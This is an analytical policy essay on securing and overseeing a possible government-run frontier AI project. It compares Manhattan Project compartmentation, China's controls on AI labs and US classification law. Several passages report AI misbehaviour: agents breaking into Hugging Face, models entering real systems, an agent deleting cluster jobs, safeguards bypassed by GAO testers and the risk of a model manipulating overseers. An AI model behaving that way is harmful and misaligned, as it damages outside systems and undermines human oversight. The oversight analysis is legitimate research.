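Aschenbrenner also argues that the government will eventually demand security that can withstand state attackers, whatever the labs want. If the government waits until superintelligence is close, the labs will have to make all the changes at once, which he expects to slow them much more than gradual tightening would.

He is probably right about how painful the change would be, but a late crackdown would also be shorter. In the example, a 10 percent slowdown over all 24 months of work adds 2.7 months. A crackdown that covered only the last six months of work would have to slow it by about 31 percent to cause the same delay. The slowdown might well be that large if researchers had to stop while the lab moved into a secure building, or if the building wasn't ready. The security professionals Dean polled leaned toward thinking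 that SL5 would take more than six months even with top-priority government help.

The SL5 Task Force's plan avoids some of this choice because labs would prepare years ahead but switch on the full restrictions only when needed. They could rehearse with one team and fix the worst procedures before everyone had to follow them. The plan would work best for protecting weights, since the model most worth stealing doesn't exist yet, but it would do little to protect methods that spies could steal in the meantime.

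### Compartmentation at Los Alamos

The same argument arose in the Manhattan Project in 1943. General Groves kept scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley from learning about work elsewhere, and he wanted similar barriers inside the new laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned that April. He told Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back", according to Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart*.

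The next month Oppenheimer started a weekly colloquium where staff could discuss the laboratory's technical problems. Groves called it a major security hazard. Oppenheimer answered that people who understood the work would better understand why it had to stay secret. Groves let the colloquium continue for morale and unity, but he banned discussion of other laboratories' work and of production schedules.

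Los Alamos tested a working bomb in July 1945, a little over two years after it opened. At least three Soviet spies worked there, and open discussion presumably helped them understand how the parts fitted together. But stricter compartmentalization might not have protected the most important secret, implosion, because one of the spies, Klaus Fuchs, worked on its theory and would have needed to know about it under almost any rules.

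Richard Feynman described something close to a small experiment in compartmentation at Los Alamos. Young technicians were running calculations on punch-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they began inventing better methods and working nights without being asked. By Feynman's account, the group had solved three problems in nine months and then solved nine in three months. Feynman told the story about thirty years later, and he had also taken charge of the group and changed how it worked, so secrecy explains only part of that ninefold difference. The story still suggests that a lab could badly underestimate how much compartmentation slows research if it counted only the hours people spent waiting.

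Leo Szilard blamed compartmentation for a larger loss. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) prepared his complaints for Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research. He wrote that from the fall of 1940, officials had restricted discussion between his group at Columbia, which studied fission, and Harold Urey's group there, which studied how to separate uranium isotopes. As a result, neither group realized that separated uranium could make a lightweight bomb, although Szilard's group had made the necessary measurements. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects, worked it out and told the Americans in mid-1941.

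Compartments can block an idea like this one, because each side had half of it. Szilard was a partisan witness, though. He gave the reactors at Hanford and one of the uranium plants no better than even odds of working, and both worked. The delays he quantified, of four and five months, came from the choice of a contractor and the location of an experimental reactor. They are evidence of poor management, and he gave no comparable figure for compartmentation.

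Groves had a broader view of the project than Szilard did. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, writes that Groves considered the scientists' work only one of many critical components. Factory workers could separate uranium without knowing what it was for, so keeping them ignorant probably did little to slow the project. An AI project could likewise tell electricians and construction crews almost nothing about its methods. Barriers between researchers working on related problems would slow it more.

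Groves also told staff to telephone him directly if anything might delay the project by even a day. By contrast, RAND's strictest level allows no exceptions to its rules, even when critical systems fail. An AI project with a few hundred researchers could copy the Los Alamos compromise by sealing the site and letting people talk inside it, but one well-placed spy could then learn nearly everything.

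### AI agents inside an isolated site

AI agents could reduce some of this slowdown. They don't need housing near the site or permission to travel, and a project could run thousands of them in a sealed building without recruiting thousands of people. They could also check code for approval and write the summaries that pass between compartments.

If AI agents did most of the research, fewer people would need to know the secrets. In Dean's scenario, about 2,000 employees at the leading American company have broad access to recent methods in 2026. Automation and tighter security cut that to 200 in 2027 and about 100 by the end of the year. The forecast, from April 2025, depends on AI research becoming almost fully automated. Even then, Dean thinks one of the 200 could plausibly be a spy.

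The draft SL5 Standard allows for agents, but an agent's model would run inside a weight enclave while its experiments ran elsewhere on the isolated network, so its instructions would have to pass through the enclave's limited outgoing connection. In the earlier example of a two-terabyte model, that connection could carry about 320 continuous streams of text. If agents kept their reasoning inside the enclave and sent out only one word in twenty, about 6,400 could work at once. That would be a large research staff, but far smaller than the millions Aschenbrenner imagines.

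Automation could also increase the share of research speed lost to human approvals. The team that spent ten days on each experiment lost 9 percent of its speed to a one-day wait. If agents cut those ten days to one, the same wait would halve the speed the team could otherwise reach. The lab could let AI approve the code, but an attacker who fooled the AI reviewer could then get malicious code into the enclave.

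The lab would have to compartmentalize its AI agents too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another. Full access makes an agent better at connecting ideas but more dangerous if someone hijacks it. The lab would face the same choice Oppenheimer did. Unlike with a physicist, though, it could copy an agent, let the copy see two compartments, and delete it after recording the one result it needed.

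### Pooled computing power

A merger might make up for the speed lost to security by giving one project several labs' chips. To cancel a 10 percent slowdown, the merged project would need to work about 11 percent faster than the leading lab would have, which seems easy with three times as many chips.

Security rules could waste part of this advantage. The draft SL5 Standard limits moving data between buildings, which may make it infeasible to train a single model across several sites. The task force mentions a speculative alternative in which sites exchange training updates by physical delivery once a day. A project that inherited three labs' data centers could still use them for separate experiments, but it might have to train its best model in whichever building was largest.

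If the project stopped serving customers, it could also use the chips that had served them for research. A lab that had used half its chips for customers could double its research computing almost immediately. Without customer revenue, it would lose this gain once it needed new chips, unless the government paid for them.

In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson expect pooling chips to speed up American AI development, but think more bureaucracy and less innovation could cancel the gain. China might also merge its own projects or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. They don't know which effects would be larger.

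Szilard's memo gives an example of how central direction can suppress a useful alternative. In September 1942, scientists in Chicago received orders to stop developing reactor cooling systems that could not produce usable amounts of plutonium by the spring of 1944. The officially favored system used helium. According to Szilard, some scientists disobeyed, and Eugene Wigner kept working on water cooling with the help of one engineer. A few months later the contractor, du Pont, abandoned helium and adopted Wigner's system. Szilard wanted 10 to 20 percent of the scientific staff to be free to follow their own ideas. An AI project could reserve a similar share of its chips for the same purpose, giving up some of the extra computing power to protect against choosing the wrong method.

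### People who want AI to slow down

Some people think frontier AI is advancing too fast to be safe and count a slowdown as a benefit of strict security. IFP, the think tank that published Nevo's SL5 proposal, examined the case for "pacing" AI in 2026. It found enough uncertainty and risk to justify preparing some policies now, but warned that any decision to slow progress should not be taken lightly.

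Security delays would be a clumsy way to control the pace of AI development. If American labs alone slowed down, they would lose some of the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work before superintelligence is built. The delays would also slow safety research. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights, so under the draft SL5 Standard they would have to work inside the enclaves, where the rules on running code are strictest.

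## China's controls on its AI companies and researchers

China is the closest existing example of a state controlling its frontier AI developers partly for security reasons. Most of these developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are still private companies. Since 2025 the government has limited where some of their researchers can travel, who can buy the companies, and what technology they can send abroad. But it has let them publish the weights of many of their best models, whereas an American government project would keep its weights secret.

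### Published rules and orders

The best-documented case is Manus, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) built by the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect. In mid-2025 the startup moved its legal home and about 40 core technical staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. On April 27, 2026, after the deal had closed, China's state planning agency ordered the two companies to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was becoming independent again to comply with regulators, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

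Nye and Sun (2026) point out in *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy* that the agency did not cite any item on China's list of export-controlled technologies. It used its power to review foreign investments, and treated the technology as Chinese because engineers had developed it in China. Beijing was protecting Manus's team and its know-how, since the company had no frontier model of its own. One of its founders said in 2025 that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

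A regulation on outbound investment took effect on July 1, 2026. Conventus Law (2026) calls it China's clearest legal basis yet for reviewing and unwinding overseas deals that involve Chinese investors.

State Council Order 841, in force since September 15, lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break the rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. In Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the other exit bans in the same article last six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit. Officials don't have to tell the person about the ban if doing so might affect national security.

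宋 and 管 (2026), in *841 号令深度解读*, a law firm's commentary, note that the order adds no general system of exit approval, so researchers in general do not have to ask permission before they travel. Immigration officials made a similar point in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), though Global Times is a state newspaper and was answering Western criticism. The order's effect depends largely on how officials use it. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), expects outsiders to learn that only from actual cases.

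### What anonymous sources report

The strictest travel limits are known only from unnamed sources. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. The reported worries were data leaks, technology theft and talent poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

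By May 2026, China's travel advice had become a requirement for some people. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, reports that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval before any trip abroad. Officials reportedly choose them for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, but seldom by people at private firms. In September, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

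According to a report relayed in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, Beijing also now requires government approval before American investors can put money into Moonshot AI, StepFun or ByteDance.

The travel reports are credible, since several news organizations have described similar measures over 18 months and the government already treats many state employees this way. They don't show how many people the limits cover or how often officials refuse a trip. Order 841 doesn't confirm the reports, because it allows a travel ban after someone has broken a rule, whereas Bloomberg's sources describe people who need permission to travel even though they haven't been accused of anything.

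### The legal means

Several laws with different purposes give the Chinese state power over AI companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep it secret. This helps Chinese agencies gain access to a lab's systems but does not protect those systems from foreign agencies.

The state-secrets law, revised in 2024, is closer to the American clearance system. People whose jobs give them access to state secrets need approval to leave the country, and they remain under restrictions for a time after they change jobs. These rules would fit the reported travel limits well, but there is no public sign that officials have classified the general research of DeepSeek or Alibaba as a state secret.

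The export-control law can apply to methods as well as goods. Article 2 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国出口管制法* (2020) covers technology, services and technical data, both when they leave China and when a Chinese citizen provides them to a foreigner. An engineer who explained a controlled method to a foreign colleague in Beijing could therefore be exporting it. The law can protect an algorithmic secret only if officials have put the method on a control list, which requires knowing that it exists.

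Nye and Sun count 14 laws that authorized exit bans by 2023. Two regulations issued in April 2026, on supply chains and on foreign sanctions, added grounds for bans that require neither a court order nor a criminal charge.

The Communist Party also operates inside companies. Its rules call for a party organization in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires the company to support that organization's activities. In a private firm, the party organization usually can't direct research, but it gives officials a regular way to learn what managers are doing. The state also sometimes takes small stakes in companies. In 2021, a state-backed entity bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. Such stakes have mostly helped the government control online content.

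Beijing has so many controls over its AI labs that it has little reason to seize one. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) calls this arrangement "state steering" and predicts formal nationalization only if the other tools fail, for example if an indispensable lab resists guidance or a war over Taiwan begins. Even then, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing and guaranteed government access.

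### Open weights and the October 2026 proposal

China tolerates open weights for commercial and strategic reasons. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that publishing weights and architectures won Chinese labs trust and users around the world, at some cost in revenue. These labs have also been fast followers, and a lab behind the leader gives away less by publishing.

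Officials began to reconsider in 2026. In May a group of Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system that would let developers release basic open-source tools after a simple filing, but would bar public release of the most sensitive frontier models or restrict them to China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the proposal. By July the commerce ministry had talked with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). One source said officials had also discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology an offense under the national security law.

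On October 16 the government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, including the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds. Accounts of the thresholds differ. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a model is covered if it was trained on "important data" and either has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or ranks among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) treats important data as a separate ground for control and adds a third threshold of 10^26 computing operations. A lab could escape the controls under the first account by leaving sensitive Chinese data out of its training set, but under the second, a very large model would need a license regardless of its training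 data.

The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and provides for streamlined procedures, such as automatic licenses, for exports that involve open-source AI. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Installing a covered model on servers abroad, however, would count as an export.

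The draft is not yet law, and the ministries set November 15 as the deadline for comments. But one part took effect immediately, requiring companies to register before they license or transfer any of the listed technologies abroad. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim system. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) quotes a report from an account affiliated with state television that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week.

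The state has claimed the power to decide whether the weights of the best models leave China, and so far it has allowed them to leave. Licensing doesn't prevent theft, because it governs only the transfers that a company chooses to make. The commerce ministry justified the draft mainly by the risk that someone would misuse the models, for example to attack critical infrastructure.

### Whether the controls work

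Between 2019 and 2025, NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China became much more likely to stay there. The approval requirement for private firms can't explain that change, because Bloomberg dates the requirement to early 2026. Better jobs in China and a less welcoming United States are more likely causes. There are no comparable figures yet for the period since the limits tightened.

The limits could also drive talent away. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough for officials to stop them. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done well at bringing researchers home, but that their trips back might now be "one way journeys". That prospect may deter some researchers abroad from returning.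 After the Manus order, Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said founders would know that "if you start in China, you stay in China", which may lead some to start their companies elsewhere.

Travel limits also keep know-how from coming in. An analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects the loss to be in the "tacit layer", the practical knowledge that people pass on in person. The limits are meant to stop that exchange, but a country that is still catching up usually learns more from it than it gives away, so China may lose more by restricting travel than the United States would.

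The Chinese state has a poor record of protecting its own secrets. In 2022 an anonymous seller asked 10 bitcoin, then about $200,000, for what appeared to be a Shanghai police database with records on a billion people. Reporters confirmed some entries by calling the people named in them. Security researchers found that a page for managing the database had been open to the internet without a password for more than a year. The authorities never publicly confirmed the leak.

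In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a private company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The files included contracts, price lists and employees' complaints about low pay. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who may have been an employee.

The Shanghai database and i-Soon leaks show the limits of controlling people's movements. The database had no password, and the person who exposed i-Soon needed only an internet connection, so a travel ban would not have prevented either leak. An exit ban can stop a researcher from taking a job abroad or meeting a foreign intelligence officer there, but the researcher can still send a file or describe a method over an encrypted call. Neither leak came from an AI lab, and two cases are too few to show that China is worse at keeping secrets than other countries.

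No theft of weights from a Chinese frontier lab has been publicly confirmed. This is weak evidence of good security, because anyone can download many of the labs' best models for free.

### What a democracy could copy

People who favor control can point to Manus, which Beijing took back from one of the world's richest firms about eight months after the sale was announced, without owning either company. Chinese labs also narrowed the gap with American ones in the summer of 2026, while the reported travel limits were in force. Even on this reading, China's example supports strong government powers over private labs more than it supports a merger or a state takeover.

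Critics see China's controls as a warning about the drawbacks of centralization. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized lab could fall behind if it lost its best researchers or answered mainly to bureaucrats, even with privileged access to state computing power. For China, it identifies the main danger as state control gradually becoming heavy enough to discourage experimentation. The controls are too new to show whether this is happening, and the summer's progress mostly reflects work and hiring from before they tightened.

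Democracies already have counterparts to some of China's controls. The United States also reviews foreign purchases and can reverse them after they close, as when it made the Chinese company Kunlun sell the dating app Grindr. In January 2025, the Biden administration adopted a rule controlling exports of the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold Shivam gives for China's draft. It exempted openly published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule.

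Exit bans would be much harder for the United States to copy. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the right to travel is part of the constitutional liberty that the government can't take away without due process. The government can still revoke a passport in a serious national security case, as the Court confirmed in 1981 when it ruled against a former CIA officer who was exposing agents. But a secret ban with no time limit, or one that covered a researcher's children, would be unlikely to survive in court. A lab can make travel limits a condition of employment, and an employee who won't accept them can resign.

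The United States would also be restricting a different workforce. DeepSeek's researchers are mostly homegrown, while many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens who chose to come. If the government stopped some of them from going home, as it did with Qian Xuesen, others would have good reason not to come.

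## Oversight of a classified AI project

American courts would probably strike down a secret exit ban like China's, but only if someone who knew about it sued. Other checks on a classified AI project would have the same weakness. Lawmakers, judges, auditors and outside scientists can correct only what they know about, and secrecy rules would keep most of them from knowing much. That would make it easier to prepare a seizure of power and harder to catch ordinary safety mistakes.

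### Who would know what

Classification in the United States rests mainly on an executive order, which the president can change. A person can normally see a classified document only if they have a clearance and officials decide they have a "need to know". Members of Congress don't need clearances, but their staff do. More sensitive work goes into special access programs, which keep a list of approved people and follow stricter rules than ordinary Top Secret work.

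| Arrangement | Who in Congress would know | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classified program | Members and cleared staff of the committees that oversee it | Its budget, aims and progress |
| Pentagon special access program | The armed services and appropriations committees | An annual report, and usually 30 days' notice before a new program starts |
| "Waived" special access program | The chair and senior minority member of each of those committees | Details that the defense secretary leaves out of the annual report |
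| Covert action abroad | As few as eight congressional leaders, if the president chooses | The existence and purpose of the operation |

The last row could cover what the government did with an AI model, such as secretly disabling a Chinese data center, but it would not cover the project itself, because building a model is not a covert action.

A classified briefing is of little use to a lawmaker who can't discuss it with anyone. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was briefed on a secret NSA surveillance program. He told Vice President Cheney in a handwritten letter that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program without consulting staff or lawyers. He would have had at least as much trouble judging whether a new AI model was safe to train.

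Inspectors general, who audit agencies from inside, can demand records and issue subpoenas. But the defense secretary can stop an audit to protect national security, as long as Congress is notified. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including those at the Defense and Energy departments, the two most likely to run an AI project.

The government can invoke the state-secrets privilege to withhold evidence in court, which sometimes ends the case. The leading precedent is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit by the widows of three civilians who died when an Air Force bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in 1948. The Supreme Court justices let the Air Force withhold its accident report, which they had not read. The daughter of one of the men found the declassified report in 2000. It described poor maintenance and gave almost no information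 about the equipment. An appeals court later refused to reopen the case, partly because details that look harmless now might have been sensitive at the time. People harmed by a classified AI system might likewise be unable to find out what went wrong.

### Work that a private lab pays for itself

The government normally can't classify a model that a lab trained with its own money. Two laws let it restrict some private work, but neither fits AI well.

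The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone thinks of it, without any official decision to classify it. In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule can constitutionally apply to private ideas. The act has no provisions on AI methods. A model that could explain how to build a nuclear weapon might contain information that the act covers, but that would give the Energy Department a claim over only a small part of the model's contents.

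The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it, and several thousand are usually in force. A lab can avoid the law by not applying for a patent, and it would not apply for one on an algorithm it wanted to keep secret.

A government that wanted to classify the labs' work would need contracts, ownership or a new law. Congress would have to debate a new law openly, which would give the public a say before the secrecy began, but contracts would not require a debate.

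### The record of secret programs

The Manhattan Project shows how little Congress can know about a very large program. Patterson (1945), the undersecretary of war, explained in a memorandum that the money came from appropriations for the Army Corps of Engineers and for "Expediting Production". He and General George Marshall had told a House subcommittee the purpose of the money only in closed, off-the-record sessions. Congressional leaders once got $800 million through Congress while only seven or eight lawmakers knew about the project, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

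Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, was one of the lawmakers who didn't know about the atomic bomb project. In June 1943 he asked about a suspicious plant in Washington State, which the Army was building to make plutonium. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, telephoned him, and Truman dropped the matter. Less than two years later he became president and had to decide whether to use the bomb.

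A history by Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*, counts the secrecy as an advantage because officials could make decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations." Such disregard was easier to defend in a world war than it would be in a peacetime race lasting several years. The secrecy was also incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists reports more than 1,500 investigations of leaks. Many members of Congress had heard about the project from constituents, Patterson noted, but Congress had no chance to debate it.

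Secret programs after the war were harder to excuse. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and found that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and plotted to kill foreign leaders, and that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King Jr. From 1945 to 1975, the NSA and its predecessors also obtained copies of international telegrams from three private companies without warrants. The companies cooperated because of official assurances, and most of their customers had no way of knowing. The committee blamed presidents of both parties and faulted Congress for failing to supervise the agencies.

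Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, a court to approve surveillance. These reforms improved oversight, but the program that troubled Rockefeller began after them and at first bypassed the court.

In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the government classified far too much. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* describes secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public can't know, and warns that too much of it leaves policymakers poorly informed. Officials were then making about 3 million new classification decisions a year, a record low, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997). The commission wanted most secrets to expire after ten years unless an agency recertified them, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Moynihan Commission calls overhaul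 secrecy system* explains. It also thought that classifying less would improve security, because officials would guard the important secrets better if there were fewer secrets overall.

The commission's first recommendation was a law to govern classification. Almost twenty years later, Tom Blanton, who directs a private archive of declassified documents, told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out, according to Unredacted's *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today* (2016).

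### The secret rules for reviewing models

The government already keeps some of its AI policy secret, even though the labs are private. In June 2026, an executive order told a group led by the NSA to develop a framework for examining new models for up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the text, the legal basis and the names of the participants (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

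*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first response was 132 pages, with almost everything redacted. In a second response, on October 30, officials withheld all 30 records they had found. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that these included the seven-page framework itself, and that officials cited national security as one of their grounds. No court is known to have ruled on whether the grounds are valid.

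Some secrecy is reasonable. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* points out that the reviews may give the government early knowledge of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private. That justifies hiding test results and methods, but not all seven pages. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the government has long published simple thresholds in export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Officials could do the same for AI, and they don't need to hide their legal authority to protect information about a model's hacking ability.

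The Commerce Department's center for testing frontier models has also become less open. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to the White House.

### What a classified project would have had to disclose

The public learned a good deal about AI accidents in 2026 because private companies described them. The table compares some of those disclosures with what existing law would probably have required of a classified project.

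| What outsiders learned | What a classified project would have had to disclose |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face | A secret report to the intelligence committees if an intelligence agency ran the project. Otherwise, no rule clearly applies |
| Anthropic's models got into real computer systems during security tests | The same, though officials might have warned the systems' owners |
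| An AI agent deleted many jobs on one of Anthropic's sensitive clusters | Probably nothing, unless an inspector or a committee asked |
| Anthropic could not stop the most sophisticated state hackers | At most, a classified assessment |

The first row differs by agency because intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees informed, including about illegal activities and significant failures. Civilian agencies must report major security incidents to Congress, but lawmakers wrote that rule for intrusions into the government's own systems. It doesn't clearly cover a government AI that breaks into someone else's systems.

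Lawmakers could respond to the attack on Hugging Face because it became public. Senator Josh Hawley then opened an investigation of OpenAI and Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded information from it, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. If a classified project had caused the attack, Hugging Face could still have reported a break-in but might never have learned who was responsible.

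The labs' reports are an incomplete record of what went wrong. Companies chose most of what they published, and Anthropic redacted parts of its risk report. OpenAI kept a 2023 intrusion into its systems quiet for more than a year.

Outsiders can also test a commercial model without the company's permission. In spring 2026 investigators from GAO, Congress's audit office, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards on each in less than 12 hours and obtained information that could help in an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). To test a classified model, GAO would have had to ask the project for access, and the project would have known about the test.

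### Fewer people to find a fault

Sharing a secret with fewer people makes it safer, but by the same reasoning as the earlier calculation about spies, it also makes a flaw more likely to go unnoticed.

Suppose each outside researcher who studies a model has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw. If 1,000 of them study it, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is about 86 percent. If the project admits only 20 equally able cleared testers, the chance is 4 percent. Cleared testers could examine the weights, which most outsiders can't, so they might be much better at finding flaws. If each were ten times as likely to succeed, 20 of them would have a 33 percent chance, and the project would need about 100 to match the outsiders. These figures are invented, and researchers who use similar methods would tend to miss the same flaws. Still, a classified project should probably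 admit many more testers than its security officers would like.

Academics couldn't repeat the project's safety experiments either. The project could publish some general results, but scientists without access to the model would have to trust them. This lack of access matters more with automated research, because the most important events may happen inside the lab, before any release. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want both the government and the public to see more of this work, but only the government would see it if the project were classified.

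### Reporting duties, pauses and protected dissent

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes the fullest set of remedies in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She draws on interviews with AI safety and governance experts, and takes no position on whether such a project should exist.

Her plan begins by having technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective computing power increases by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a prepared list. For emergencies, she suggests a system like CRITIC, which carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

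Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by telling a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping it stopped. Before resuming the run, and at other set points such as before the project used a model internally, staff would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of a board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to produce such evidence for very advanced models, in which case the project would have to wait. That rule would be hard to follow if officials believed China was a few months behind.

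Congress would create the board and give it binding powers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing its members much as the government chooses those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The nuclear board has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. It can only make recommendations, but it publishes regular reports from sites that do highly classified work, including Los Alamos. An AI project could also publish accounts of its accidents without revealing its methods.

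The board's independence is the weak point. The closest analogy Hastings-Woodhouse finds for a body with binding powers is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its members serve fixed terms, but Trump dismissed one in June 2025. A president who wanted to continue training could try to dismiss a board member who voted to stop it.

Staff could take technical disputes to a panel of experts outside their chain of command, as they can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A representative could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. Existing law might not protect people who used this channel. Contractors are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but that is hard to prove when experts dispute the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

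The law already lets people in secret programs take certain concerns to an inspector general, and intelligence staff can go on to the intelligence committees if they follow set steps. They can't lawfully take classified information to a newspaper or an uncleared scientist, whereas an employee of a private lab can sometimes take unclassified information to either. The approved route can also fail. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. Officials can also revoke a whistleblower's clearance, which usually means the whistleblower loses their job. Revoking a clearance as punishment is illegal, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals can't review the merits of a clearance decision.

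### Cleared auditors and technical staff for Congress

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that auditors examine model weights inside SCIFs. They proposed this for private labs after someone at a company that had received a model from the French lab Mistral leaked it. Testers who can only send questions to a model tend to do shallow work, but giving them a copy of the weights risks a leak. In a SCIF, they could study the weights freely but couldn't take anything out. Volkov and colleagues don't estimate how much this would slow auditors down. Working in a SCIF also wouldn't make auditors independent of a classified project, since the project could decide whom to clear and what they could say afterward. To make them independent, Congress would have to give them the right to enter and to report to its committees.

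Lawmakers would also need staff who could understand the reports. Congress once had the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied scientific questions for it, including classified ones. In 1988 the office warned that software for a proposed missile defense system might well fail catastrophically the first time the country needed it. The Pentagon would not clear parts of that report for publication. Congress closed the office in 1995. A similar staff for AI would need access to every compartment of the project and permission to brief any member responsible for overseeing it. Without that permission, a lawmaker would be left without expert advice, as Rockefeller was.

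### Whether private labs are any more accountable

Supporters of a government project can reply that private labs are secretive too, and that nobody elects their executives. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, complains that the labs test their models behind closed doors and that public safety depends on a few executives' discretion. She doesn't think review by intelligence officials would be any better. The Associated Press notes that the labs can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that signatories of the September accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, but auditors have an obvious incentive to avoid displeasing the companies that hire them.

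A government project would answer to a president and depend on Congress for money, and a committee that disliked what it heard could cut the budget. Voters have no comparable control over Anthropic. But elected officials need enough information to know when to use their authority, and the few leaders briefed on a classified project would depend on the project itself for nearly everything they know about it. With private labs, lawmakers can also ask competitors, customers, former employees and independent researchers. They can subpoena a company's executives, who can't claim executive privilege as a president can.

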